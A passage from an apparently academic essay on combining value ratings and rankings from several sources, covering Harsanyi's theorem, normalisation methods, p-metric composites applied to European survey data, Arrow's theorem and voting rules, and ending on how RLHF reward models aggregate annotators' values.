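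*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025), a paper on automated systems that serve several users at once, warns that designers often assume full comparability without realising it, which can have unintended effects on fairness. Assuming too little comparability can also rule out meaningful trade-offs. What one may assume depends partly on what the numbers stand for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that comparisons of private experience are harder to justify than comparisons of resources or of what people are able to do. By the same reasoning, it should be harder to compare two people's depth of conviction than the sacrifices they make for a cause.

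A sacrifice can serve as an outside measure for comparing ratings. Caradonna and Raines (2026) make this idea precise in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. They count people's utilities as comparable when some real or abstract good serves as a common unit, so that adding *t* units of it raises everyone's utility by *t*. Such a good is hard to find in practice. An hour of volunteering, for example, can be a bigger sacrifice for a single parent than for a retired person. Money has similar problems. Caradonna and Raines construct a case in which adding up utilities measured in money reverses the ranking of two tax reforms that raise equal revenue.

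Sen's framework also fails to distinguish a real change in how much the sources care from a change of scale, which matters to anyone comparing ratings over time. If all the sources came to care twice as much about everything and doubled their ratings, the numbers would look the same as if someone had replaced a 10-point scale with a 20-point one. Morreau and Weymark (2016) raise this objection in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* and add the scale itself to the information a rule receives. The philosopher Jacob Nebel distinguishes the two cases by replacing the numbers with the properties they represent.

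### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem seems to offer a reason for combining ratings by adding them up. It relies on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's method of measuring utility through choices between lotteries. The method assigns a person's best option a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a middling option for certain and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the best option and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, the middling option has a utility of 0.8. The method produces an interval scale for each person whose preferences between lotteries meet the consistency conditions known as the axioms of expected utility theory.

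Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the theorem with three premises:

- Each source's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking obeys them too.
- If every source finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and if some source also finds it better, it is better overall.

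It follows that the overall ranking orders options by a weighted sum of the sources' utilities:

overall value = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *wₙuₙ*, with positive weights

The theorem concerns options such as policies, and a lottery between two policies is easy to understand. It is unclear what a lottery between honesty and loyalty would be, so anyone applying the theorem to value profiles first has to use the profiles to rate options.

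The three premises don't determine the weights. Suppose a town can build a park or a library. One source gives the park a utility of 1 and the library 0, and the other source does the opposite. Weights of 2 and 1 favour the park, while weights of 1 and 2 favour the library. Both sets of weights satisfy the premises, because a weighted sum of expected utilities is itself an expected utility, and it rises whenever one source gains and none loses. The result can be written as an unweighted sum, but then the choice of units for each source's utilities sets the weights. As *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) explains, the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of the utilities has a meaning of its own. So even with Harsanyi's theorem, whoever sets the weights has to compare utilities between sources.

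The premises are open to objections as well. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond questioned whether the overall ranking should obey expected utility theory. If two people need the same indivisible good and have equal claims to it, many would think it fairer to toss a coin than to give it to one of them outright, but a weighted sum can't rank the coin toss above both outright gifts. The third premise is doubtful when sources disagree about facts. Two sources might both support a curfew, one because they want more police on the streets and expect the curfew to bring more, the other because they want fewer and expect it to bring fewer. Their agreement is then a poor reason to think the curfew good. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) also cites a proof by Philippe Mongin that when people differ in both tastes and beliefs, society's preferences can't both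 respect unanimity and follow expected utility theory.

Sen made the best-known criticism, which the economist John Weymark later formalised. Even if overall value is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, these utilities may not measure how well off people are or how much they care. The woman who gave the middling option a utility of 0.8 may consider it nearly as good as the best, or she may consider it only 40 per cent of the way from worst to best and dislike gambling. She would make the same choices between lotteries in both cases.

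The difference can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose there are two people like her. One policy gives both of them the middling option, and another gives one the best and the other the worst. Adding their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities favours the first policy, 1.6 to 1. If the middling option is 40 per cent of the way from the worst to the best in welfare, adding their welfare favours the second, 1 to 0.8. On Sen and Weymark's view, Harsanyi's proof is about sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and a utilitarian needs a further argument that these utilities measure welfare.

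Harsanyi dismissed Sen's objection. If we use these utilities to represent people's interests when we choose policies, he replied, refusing to call them welfare is a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks he failed to grasp Sen's point but defends his conclusion. Before decision theory, she argues, people could say that one life was better than another, but words such as "well-being" didn't settle which of several numerical scales measured how much better. Harsanyi chose a scale and then asked whether utilitarianism was true on it, and Greaves considers the remaining dispute one about words. She accepts, however, that he established only a weighted sum.

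Others have looked for a feature that sets the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale apart. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but argues that their proposal falls short as a normative argument. Caradonna and Raines offer a newer defence. They prove that if people follow expected utility theory and their preferences are varied enough, the only utilities with a common unit are essentially von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, their normalised logarithms, or simple combinations of these. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the utilities, much like taking a geometric mean. The result narrows the choice a good deal, but someone still has to choose the unit, and different units can lead to different rankings. Caradonna and Raines also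 state that their utilities need not reflect what people feel.

Greaves's reply is most convincing when choices between lotteries are the only evidence of how strongly people care. Sources that have filled in a rating scale have provided other evidence. If a source rates an option 4 out of 10 but its choices between lotteries imply 0.8, whoever builds the composite has to decide which number to use. Harsanyi's theorem covers only the number implied by the lottery choices.

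### Equal ranges or equal variances

If the sources share no common unit, we can impose one. The simplest method is *range normalisation*, which sets each source's lowest rating to 0 and its highest to 1. Peitler and Schlag show that this method follows from a natural set of conditions. They keep Harsanyi's requirements and add *anonymity*, which means that the result doesn't change if people swap preferences. They also require, roughly, that an unavailable option affect the ranking only if it extends somebody's range. Together these conditions fix the weights that Harsanyi left open, and the resulting rule adds up range-normalised utilities.

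Peitler and Schlag prove this for two versions of the rule. One sets each person's range by the available options, the other by every option that could arise. An example they take from Pearce shows that this choice can change which plan wins. Four healthy children would each get 1,001 toys under plan X and 1,000 under plan Y. A fifth child has a fatal illness, which Y would cure and X would not. If only X and Y set the range, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0 to each healthy child, so X wins by 4 to 1. If the range also includes plans under which the healthy children would die, one toy is a tiny fraction of it, and Y wins easily. Similarly, when sources rate a list of values, adding a value that one source rates very low stretches that source's range and shrinks its influence on everything else.

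In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue for equalising the *variance* instead. Variance is the average squared distance of a source's ratings from their mean, and its square root is the *standard deviation*. They mainly consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, so their sources are theories, each weighted by how probable the person thinks it is. They test methods by a *principle of equal say*, which requires that two theories the person considers equally probable have equal influence on her decisions.

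Range normalisation fails this test, they argue, when one theory puts almost everything at the two ends of its scale. In their example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. With equal ranges, the lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie should tell the truth and let her family die.

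The same difference between methods can appear with ordinary ratings. Source H considers three values all-important and three worthless. Source J feels strongly about loyalty and gives everything else a low rating:

| | Honesty | Loyalty | Fairness | Tradition | Freedom | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source H | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Source J | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
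| Mean, equal ranges | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mean, equal variances | 6.5 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Both sources use the full range from 0 to 10, so equalising the ranges changes nothing, and honesty still comes first. But H's ratings are much more spread out. Their mean is 5 and each is 5 away from it, so the squared distances add up to 150. J's mean is 3, and its squared distances add up to 64. Equalising the variances means multiplying J's ratings by √150/√64, or about 1.53, which puts loyalty first.

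MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a geometrical reason for preferring variance. A source that rated every value the same would have no effect on their order, so we can measure a source's influence by how far its ratings are from uniform. If each source is a point with one coordinate per value, its straight-line distance to the nearest uniform profile is the square root of the summed squared deviations from its mean rating, about 12.2 for H and 8 for J. For a fixed list of values, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so sources at equal distances have equal variance.

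The argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is instead the largest gap in any single coordinate, the same reasoning leads back to range normalisation. If it is the sum of the gaps in all the coordinates, the reasoning leads to a third method, which equalises the average distance from the median. The three philosophers acknowledge that straight-line distance isn't obviously right, and they offer a second argument based on voting power. A small increase in any theory's probability should improve the resulting decisions by the same amount, as judged by that theory. They prove that only variance normalisation achieves this. But if one counts only how often the increase changes the decision, and not how much the change matters, the argument instead supports equalising the average gap between pairs of options.

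Having two independent arguments for variance strengthens the case for it, but each depends on a choice that a critic could reasonably make differently. A collaborator on the project wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled method had, in a certain sense, failed.

Other methods are easier to reject. Sen mentioned setting each person's worst option to 0 and making the utilities add up to 1, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why one shouldn't equalise the distance between the mean and the maximum. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord object that such methods, for no good reason, give a theory on which a few options are terrible more or less influence than its mirror image, on which a few are wonderful. Asking sources to divide a fixed total between values, as the four friends did when they chose between a private car and car sharing, also imposes a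 common unit. It gives each friend the same total, so it doesn't show whether one friend cares more than another about the whole question.

All these methods can erase real differences. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) describes two people bargaining over an item that one values at $100 and the other at $50. It seems reasonable to give it to the first, but a rule that ignores each person's scale must treat the case as if both valued the item at $50. Normalising can also magnify noise, which was Schwartz's objection to dividing profiles by their spread. A source that gives five values a 5 and a sixth value a 6 has hardly expressed a preference, yet range normalisation stretches that one-point difference to the full range from 0 to 1.

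Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the purpose of the composite. If the purpose is a fair decision among people, equal say is obviously appealing, and as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes, normalising stops anyone from dominating the result by reporting enormous numbers. The case for equal say is weaker if the purpose is to estimate what is really valuable. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and it seems to apply to texts too. A professional code isn't entitled to influence, and if it presents most of its rules as minor, rescaling its ratings until those rules look very important misrepresents it.

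Whichever method one chooses, it is safer to normalise once, over the full list of values, than separately for each comparison. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove that normalising afresh for each decision can produce circular rankings. In the first section's table of honesty, loyalty and fairness, for example, normalising each pair of values separately makes every source's preference count the same, however large the gap in its ratings. Honesty then beats loyalty by two sources to one, loyalty beats fairness, and fairness beats honesty. Normalising once gives a three-way tie, since each source's ratings are 8, 5 and 2 in some order.

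When no argument settles which method to use, it helps to report how much the sources' units would have to differ to change the result. In the table for H and J, loyalty overtakes honesty if a point from J is worth more than 1.25 points from H. Someone who knows both sources may be able to judge whether that is likely, even if they can't say exactly how the points compare.

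## Combining ratings

If the sources' ratings share a scale, we can look for the composite profile nearest to all of them at once. The result depends on how we measure nearness. Minimizing the sum of the distances gives the median, minimizing the sum of their squares gives the mean, and minimizing the largest distance gives the midpoint between the two most extreme sources.

### One formula for several averages

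Let *rᵢ* be source *i*'s rating of a value, *wᵢ* the weight of that source, and *c* the composite's rating of the value. The *p-metric* defines the distance between the composite and the sources as

distance = (*w*₁|*r*₁ − *c*|ᵖ + … + *wₙ*|*rₙ* − *c*|ᵖ)^(1/*p*), with *p* at least 1

The higher *p* is, the more the large gaps dominate. A gap of 2 counts twice as much as a gap of 1 when *p* is 1, four times as much when *p* is 2, and about a thousand times as much when *p* is 10. For a whole profile, one adds these terms over all the values. For any finite *p*, the best rating for each value doesn't depend on the ratings for the others, so one can find each rating separately.

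Suppose all the weights are equal. With *p* = 1, raising *c* slightly takes it further from every source below it and closer to every source above it, by the same amount each time. The total therefore falls as long as more sources lie above *c* than below it, and it is lowest at the median. With *p* = 2, the total is lowest at the mean, where the deviations above and below cancel out. With *p* = ∞, the limit as *p* grows, only the largest gap matters, and it is smallest at the *midrange*, halfway between the lowest and highest ratings.

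If five sources rate honesty 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10, for example, each composite does best by its own measure:

| Composite | Sum of gaps | Sum of squared gaps | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median (2) | 10 | 66 | 8 |
| Mean (3.6) | 12.8 | 53.2 | 6.4 |
| Midrange (5.5) | 18.5 | 71.25 | 4.5 |

The fifth source is an outlier. If it had answered 5 instead of 10, the median would still be 2, but the mean would fall to 2.6 and the midrange to 3. Adding more sources limits how far one rating can move the mean, but not the midrange. With a thousand sources and a scale from 0 to 10, changing one rating moves the mean by at most 0.01 but can still move the midrange by 5.

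Whether this protection is desirable depends on why the outlier is there. The 10 might be a mistake, or it might come from the only source that has thought hard about honesty. The median also hides how strongly a large minority feels, because it would stay at 2 even if the fourth source also gave a 10 instead of a 3.

The mean requires only comparable gaps on the scale, but the midrange also requires comparable levels, because one has to identify the extreme sources before averaging them. A source can pull the mean or the midrange, but not the median, towards its own view by exaggerating.

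Dietrich and List restate Galton's majority argument for the median in positive terms. With an odd number of sources, the median is the only rating that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. But this argument applies to one value at a time. Suppose Source K rates both honesty and loyalty 0, Source L rates honesty 10 and loyalty 0, and Source M rates honesty 0 and loyalty 10. The median is 0 for both values. The straight-line distance from this composite is 10 points for both L and M, but they are only about 8.2 points from a composite that rates both values 2.1. If sources prefer the closer profile, two of the three would vote to replace the medians.

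The composite with both ratings at 2.1 also has the smallest total straight-line distance from the sources, 19.3 compared with 20 for the medians. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) studies how much worse than the best point separate medians can be by this measure. So with several values, "the median profile" can mean either the separate medians or the point with the smallest total distance, and the majority argument doesn't guarantee that either will beat every alternative in a vote.

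Other quantiles are nearest to the sources if the distance gives more weight to differences in one direction than in the other. If a composite that is too high for a source counts three times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, the nearest rating is a quarter of the way up the ordered list. Dietrich and List see a reason to choose such a quantile when one wants a rating that only a minority considers too high, or only a minority too low. For instance, a hospital setting a minimum standard of privacy might take the rating three-quarters of the way up, so that no more than a quarter of its staff find the standard too low.

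Dietrich and List also cite a result showing that a suitable quantile can correct for a common tendency to over- or underestimate. If people overstate how much they value honesty, a lower quantile may be closer to the truth. But choosing the right quantile requires knowing how much they overstate it, which questionnaires rarely show.

### The value systems of 34 countries

*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) uses the p-metric to combine whole systems of values and applies the method to 34 countries in the European Values Study, which is separate from the European Social Survey. The paper presents this case as a simplified illustration, not as a finding about European values. The example is still useful for seeing how the choices of *p* and weights affect a composite, because the paper gives the figures for every country.

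In this method, a value system has two parts. One part rates actions against each value, on the same scale from −1 to 1 as benevolence in the traffic accident. These ratings can differ between cultures. At a funeral, for example, people in Western cultures show respect by wearing black and people in Asian cultures by wearing white. The other part records preferences between values, as a number from 0 to 1 for each pair, where 0.5 means indifference. The method combines the two parts separately, so a user can choose a different *p* for each.

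The European case has two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, adoption by homosexual couples and divorce. Lera-Leri and colleagues set each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness to the share of its citizens who call religion important in their lives. This preference is 0.94 for Georgia and 0.22 for Czechia, the lowest of all.

For the judgements, Lera-Leri and colleagues divided each country's respondents into those who call religion important and those who don't. The survey also asked whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and whether divorce can be justified. The religious respondents' answers served as the judgements of religiosity, and the other respondents' answers as those of permissiveness. The survey had no questions about refraining from these actions, so they assumed that refraining scores the exact opposite of acting.

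These steps limit what any composite of the data can mean. The question about religion doesn't mention permissiveness, and someone who finds religion unimportant may be strict about divorce. A score of 0.94 also measures how many Georgians call religion important, not how strongly they prefer it to something else. The labels "permissiveness" for non-religious people and "religiosity" for religious people seem to fit some countries badly. Non-religious Georgians give divorce −0.32, which is much less permissive than the 0.53 that religious Danes give it.

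Lera-Leri and colleagues first gave every country the same weight and then weighted countries by population. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, repeated the exercise and added results for *p* = 2 and *p* = 3. These are the composite preferences for religiosity over permissiveness:

| | Equal weights | Population weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
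| *p* = 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| *p* = 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| *p* = 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| *p* = ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With equal weights, religiosity comes first in every row. With population weights, permissiveness comes first until *p* reaches 3, because Germany, France and Great Britain all lean towards it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for representing diverse views in AI systems, describes equal weighting, population weighting and max-min welfare as reflecting different normative priorities. Here the choice between them determines which value Europe is said to prefer.

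The figure of 0.504 is the least secure of these results. In the published list, 17 countries are below 0.5 and 17 are above it. The closest on either side are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51. Moving the composite between those two figures takes it further from 17 countries and closer to the other 17 by the same amount, so the total distance stays at 6.14. Every figure from 0.48 to 0.51 therefore minimises the distance, and 0.49 fits the data as well as 0.504 does.

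Lera-Leri and colleagues acknowledge that the preference is barely noticeable at *p* = 1, but they conclude that religiosity comes first at every *p*. If they had followed the convention of taking the lower of the two middle ratings, permissiveness would have come first at *p* = 1. It would be more accurate to report the range and say that *p* = 1 does not determine the order.

The same problem affects the judgements. For adoption as judged by religiosity, any figure from −0.41 to −0.27 is equally good at *p* = 1, and the published composite is −0.288. All of these figures are negative, so this time the conclusion holds.

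At *p* = ∞, the composite preference is the midpoint between the highest and lowest countries' figures. Georgia's 0.94 and Czechia's 0.22 give 0.58, and the other 32 countries' figures could be anything in between without changing it. Without Georgia in the survey, the highest figure would have been Montenegro's 0.87, and the composite would have been 0.545. Population makes no difference because the effect of the weights fades as *p* grows.

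The published judgements at *p* = ∞ are not the only ones that minimise the formula. For divorce as judged by permissiveness, the 2022 paper gives 0.234 and the 2024 paper gives 0.159. Both values minimise the formula because, when it covers all the judgements at once, only the largest gap between a country and the composite counts, and that gap concerns adoption. Non-religious respondents give adoption −0.85 in Azerbaijan and 0.70 in Iceland, so at least one of these countries must be 0.775 or more from the composite. For divorce, the extremes are −0.45 in Armenia and 0.76 in Sweden, and any composite from −0.015 to 0.325 is within 0.775 of both. Taking the midrange of each judgement separately removes the ambiguity and gives about 0.155 for divorce.

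The population-weighted mean is the easiest figure to interpret when describing the people of these countries. Each country's figure is a share of its citizens, so the weighted mean estimates that 49.5 per cent of people across the 34 countries call religion important. Given sampling error, the true share could be above half. None of the other figures in the table estimates a share of the combined population, and 0.444 makes the lean away from religion look much larger than it is.

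### Whether p = 1 is utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian

Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* an "ethical principle". The composite is supposed to be utilitarian and maximise utility at *p* = 1, and to be egalitarian and maximise fairness at *p* = ∞. They take this reading from Jacinto González-Pachón and Carlos Romero, whose 2016 paper *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* derives three principles, named after those thinkers, as special cases of minimising a p-metric.

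The labels are correct if a source's welfare falls by exactly its distance from the composite. *FLIGHT* (Vummintala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a planner placing a facility on a street where people live. If each person's utility is 1 minus their distance to the facility, the median location maximizes total utility, and the midpoint between the two people at the ends maximizes the utility of whoever is worst off.

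But a utilitarian adds up welfare, however welfare relates to distance. Vummintala and colleagues allow for different relations. If a person's loss grows with the square of the distance, total welfare is highest at the mean. If it grows with the cube, total welfare is highest at the *p* = 3 composite, and so on. Every finite *p* is therefore utilitarian on some assumption about loss. The usual practice of calling *p* = 1 "utilitarian" assumes that being two points away is exactly twice as bad as being one point away. If people hardly notice small departures from their values but can't tolerate large ones, a utilitarian has a reason to choose a higher *p*.

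The egalitarian label still applies after this change. As long as everyone's welfare falls with distance in the same way, the most distant source is the worst off, whatever the shape of the curve. The label stops applying when the same distance reduces some sources' welfare more than others'. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020) treats distance, welfare and satisfaction as separate measures, and defines a person's satisfaction by comparing the distance travelled with the furthest that person might have had to travel. In the European case, a composite could be up to 0.94 from Georgia but only 0.78 from Czechia. Maximising the satisfaction of the least satisfied country gives a composite of about 0.547 instead of 0.58.

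Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also let the loss differ between sources. They divide each gap by 1 minus the weight that the source gives to the value, then square the result, so the same gap adds more to the loss when the source gives the value more weight. For the four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing, the mean safety ratings were 3.5 for the car and 4 for sharing. Minimising their total loss instead gives about 3.1 and 4.6, mainly because Friend 2, who gives safety the largest weight, thinks sharing is safer. Both pairs minimise a sum of losses, so calling the method utilitarian doesn't settle which pair to use.

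Even with an agreed measure of welfare, it can be unclear how unfair a composite is. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location using Predictions* (2025) notes that minimising the largest distance and maximising the lowest utility pick the same location, but give different impressions of how far another location falls short. For example, the composite of 0.504 is 0.436 from Georgia, while the midrange is 0.36 from Georgia. If utility is 1 minus distance, the composite gives Georgia 21 per cent more distance than the midrange but only 12 per cent less utility.

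A more basic difficulty is that a value profile records what a source considers important, not what it stands to gain or lose. A professional code has no welfare, and the people with the most at stake need not have the most extreme ratings. Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend *p* = ∞, which they call Rawlsian, for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, because these matter enormously to a small group. Suppose wheelchair users rate accessibility 9 and everyone else rates it between 3 and 5. The midrange is 6, which gives the small group a larger say. But if a single resident who doesn't need a ramp rates accessibility 0, the midrange falls to 4.5, because it depends only on the highest and lowest ratings, regardless of who has the most at stake.

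Abia Alonso and colleagues also suggest an intermediate *p* to make up for low turnout among poorer citizens. This would help those citizens only if their ratings were far from everyone else's. If the wealthy held the extreme views, a higher *p* would increase their influence instead. Giving more weight to the groups that turned out less would correct for low turnout more directly.

The result also depends on whose welfare is supposed to be equal. The figure of 0.58 is a compromise between countries. If the sources were individual respondents instead, each would score 1 for calling religion important and 0 otherwise. The midrange would then be 0.5 as long as at least one person was on each side, and the median would be 0 or 1, depending on the majority.

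The 2024 paper had this problem with survey answers from 795 residents of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The residents had divided 100 points among six energy policies and given their reasons, from which researchers estimated each person's values. Each person's record had 30 entries, one for each pairing of five values with the six policies. An entry was 1 if the value was relevant to the policy and 0 if it wasn't. At *p* = 1, all 30 entries of the composite were 0, because no entry was 1 for a majority of residents. The most common connection, between leadership and a policy in which the municipality takes charge, applied to 45.2 per cent of them. At *p* = ∞, all 30 entries were 0.5. Of the three methods, only the mean preserved any information about which values residents connected with which policies.

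When the residents' rankings of the five values were combined, cost-effectiveness came first and nature and landscape second for every *p* tested from 2 to 10. At *p* = ∞, all five values tied for third place, so the composite didn't put any value ahead of another. This reduced the largest gap between a resident's ranking and the composite from three places to two, but raised the average gap by up to 8 per cent.

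To help users choose *p*, Lera-Leri and colleagues calculate a *transition point*, the *p* whose composite is equally far from the composites at *p* = 1 and *p* = ∞. They count a lower *p* as leaning utilitarian and a higher *p* as leaning egalitarian. The transition point was near 3 in the Dutch case and between 2 and 3 in the European one. In the 2022 analysis with population weights, *p* = 2.5 was on the egalitarian side for judgements and slightly on the utilitarian side for preferences, so a given *p* doesn't stand for a fixed ethical position. The calculation helps find where the composite changes, but it gives no moral reason to choose a particular *p*. Reporting results for several settings of *p* is safer, because readers can then see whether the order of the values depends on *p*.

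### Comparing decisions instead of profiles

Abia Alonso and colleagues propose a measure closer to what people have at stake. Under *minimal decision divergence*, the composite should lead to decisions as similar as possible to those that each source's own profile would lead to. For a city budget, one would work out which projects would be funded under each resident's values, then look for the composite whose list of projects differs least from the residents' lists. The p-metric can still be used, applied to differences between decisions instead of differences between ratings.

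Suppose five residents can have either street lights or a park. Lights promote only safety and the park promotes only nature, and each resident divides a weight of 1 between the two values. Three residents give safety 0.55 and the other two give it 0.1. The mean weight for safety is 0.37, so the mean profile leads to the park, although three residents' own profiles lead to the lights. Any composite profile that gives safety more than 0.5 leads to the lights and disagrees with only two residents, which is the fewest possible.

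The example also shows a weakness of minimal decision divergence. A weight of 0.51 for safety does no better than a weight of 1, which would mean that nature doesn't matter at all, and no resident believes that. The method therefore suits a composite meant for making decisions better than one meant to describe what people value. One could choose the composite nearest to the residents' profiles from among those that lead to the best decisions. Including more decisions would also narrow the choice, but the composite would then depend on which projects happened to be on the list.

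The method still requires a choice of *p*. Minimising the total disagreement over one yes-or-no decision amounts to a majority vote, which two residents lose. Minimising the largest disagreement can't decide between the options, because someone is completely opposed to each. The advantage of a profile over a direct vote on the projects, which may seem simpler, is that a city can apply it to projects that nobody has voted on yet and can estimate it for people who don't vote.

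Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say that their method implements minimal decision divergence. Each source has a limit on how far the composite may be from its profile, and sources that can't agree within their limits form separate groups with separate composites. But these limits apply to profiles, not decisions. In the example with the lights and the park, a composite of 0.49 is only 0.06 from the three residents who favour lights but leads to the park, while a composite of 1 is 0.45 from them and leads to the lights.

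In their tests, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also set the limits using the distances between participants' profiles, instead of asking people how much they would concede. They judge the composites by how close these are to the members' profiles, so the higher utilities they report don't show that the composites lead to decisions closer to those the members would make.

In 2025, Abia Alonso and colleagues knew of no method designed for a particular kind of decision, and they expected such methods to need more research, data and computing power than a general formula. Checking an existing combined profile is much easier. For the four friends, one can score each option by multiplying its rating on each value by that value's weight and adding the results. Under the mean profile, car sharing scores 4.28 and the private car 3.54. Three of the friends' own profiles also favour sharing, while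 Friend 1's favours the private car.

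## Combining rankings and pairwise comparisons

Many sources rank values without scoring them. A charter may put honesty above loyalty without giving a margin, and people often find it easier to choose between two options than to rate either one. Rankings also avoid the question of whether a score of 4 means the same thing in different sources. But combining rankings by majority vote can produce a cycle, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A.

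The three sources in the first section's table show how this happens. Their ratings give these rankings:

- Source A: honesty, loyalty, fairness
- Source B: loyalty, fairness, honesty
- Source C: fairness, honesty, loyalty

Honesty beats loyalty by two sources to one, loyalty beats fairness, and fairness beats honesty, just as when we normalised each pair of values separately. Each source is consistent, but whichever value the composite puts first, two of the three sources prefer another value. A loop of majority preferences like this is called a *Condorcet cycle*. A *Condorcet winner* is a value that beats every other value in a majority vote, and this example has none.

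### Arrow's theorem

Other methods besides majority voting have this kind of trouble. Arrow's theorem covers all rules that turn the rankings of a finite number of sources into one ranking of at least three values. Its conditions are the same as for ratings and are usually called *unrestricted domain* (the rule accepts any rankings), *consistency* (the result may contain ties but no cycles), *unanimity*, *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (the order of two values depends only on how the sources order those two) and *no dictator*.

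Arrow proved that no rule meets all five. The proof is short for three sources and a rule that treats all sources alike and all values alike. Because of independence, such a rule must settle every two-to-one split the same way, whether for the majority, for the minority, or as a tie. Following the majority produces the cycle above, and following the minority reverses it. Now suppose every split is a tie. If two sources rank honesty, loyalty, fairness and the third ranks loyalty, fairness, honesty, then honesty ties with both loyalty and fairness, so loyalty and fairness should tie too. But all three sources put loyalty above fairness. The full theorem takes longer to prove because it also covers rules that favour some sources or values.

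Any method of combining rankings must therefore fail at least one of the theorem's conditions. Voting on each pair separately fails consistency, and most other methods fail independence. The theorem does not apply to averaging ratings, because ratings contain more information than rankings, but averaging requires that ratings from different sources be comparable.

### Four rules and one cycle

Suppose there are eleven sources, of which five share A's ranking, four share B's and two share C's. Honesty now beats loyalty by 7 to 4, loyalty beats fairness by 9 to 2, and fairness beats honesty by 6 to 5. This is still a cycle, but some of the majorities are much larger than others, and four well-known rules give four different results:

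| Rule | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Borda | Loyalty, honesty, fairness |
| Kemeny | Honesty, loyalty, fairness |
| Copeland | Three-way tie |
| Maximal lottery | Honesty 64%, fairness 27%, loyalty 9% |

The *Borda rule* ranks each value by its *Borda score*, which is how often the sources prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. Seven of the 11 sources prefer honesty to loyalty and five prefer it to fairness, so honesty scores (7 + 5)/22, or about 0.55. Loyalty scores (4 + 9)/22, or about 0.59, and fairness scores about 0.36. Loyalty comes first because it beats fairness by nine sources to two.

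The *Kemeny rule* picks the ranking that reverses as few of the sources' pairwise preferences as possible. Ranking honesty first, loyalty second and fairness third reverses the preferences of 4 sources on honesty against loyalty, 2 on loyalty against fairness and 6 on honesty against fairness, for a total of 12 reversals. The next best ranking has 14. Like the median for ratings, this rule minimises a sum of distances from the sources. It is hard to compute for long lists, because even ten values have 3,628,800 possible rankings.

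The *Copeland rule* counts how many rivals each value beats by majority. Each of the three beats one, so they tie. The size of a majority doesn't matter, so a 9–2 win counts the same as a 6–5 win.

A *maximal lottery* gives each value a probability instead of a rank. If one value is drawn from this lottery and another from any other lottery, and the sources vote between the two, the value from the other lottery never gets more votes on average. In the example, the probabilities are 7/11 for honesty, 3/11 for fairness and 1/11 for loyalty. Suppose the other lottery always picks loyalty. Honesty beats loyalty by 3 votes and is drawn 7 times in 11, while fairness loses to loyalty by 7 votes and is drawn 3 times in 11, so the gains and losses cancel out. These probabilities are not importance weights, since loyalty has the smallest even though nine of the eleven sources put it above fairness.

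Borda, Copeland and Kemeny return rankings, which a maximal lottery does not, but they violate independence. Without fairness on the list, all three would put honesty above loyalty, by 7 votes to 4. When fairness is included, Borda puts loyalty first and Copeland produces a tie. Kemeny puts honesty above fairness, but would reverse them if loyalty were removed.

There is a case for letting a third value affect how two others compare. Under Borda, a source that ranks honesty first and loyalty last adds more to honesty's score relative to loyalty's than a source that ranks honesty just above loyalty, and the wider gap may well reflect a stronger preference. But the size of the gap also depends on which other values whoever wrote the codebook chose to list.

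When a Condorcet winner exists, Kemeny and Copeland put it first and the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1, but Borda may rank another option above it. This matters because the usual way of training AI systems on human preferences amounts to Borda.

### What a reward model computes

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a developer shows people, called annotators, two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer then fits a *reward model*, a function that scores every answer, and trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. If annotators really do disagree, fitting the reward model combines their values, whether or not anyone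 intended that.

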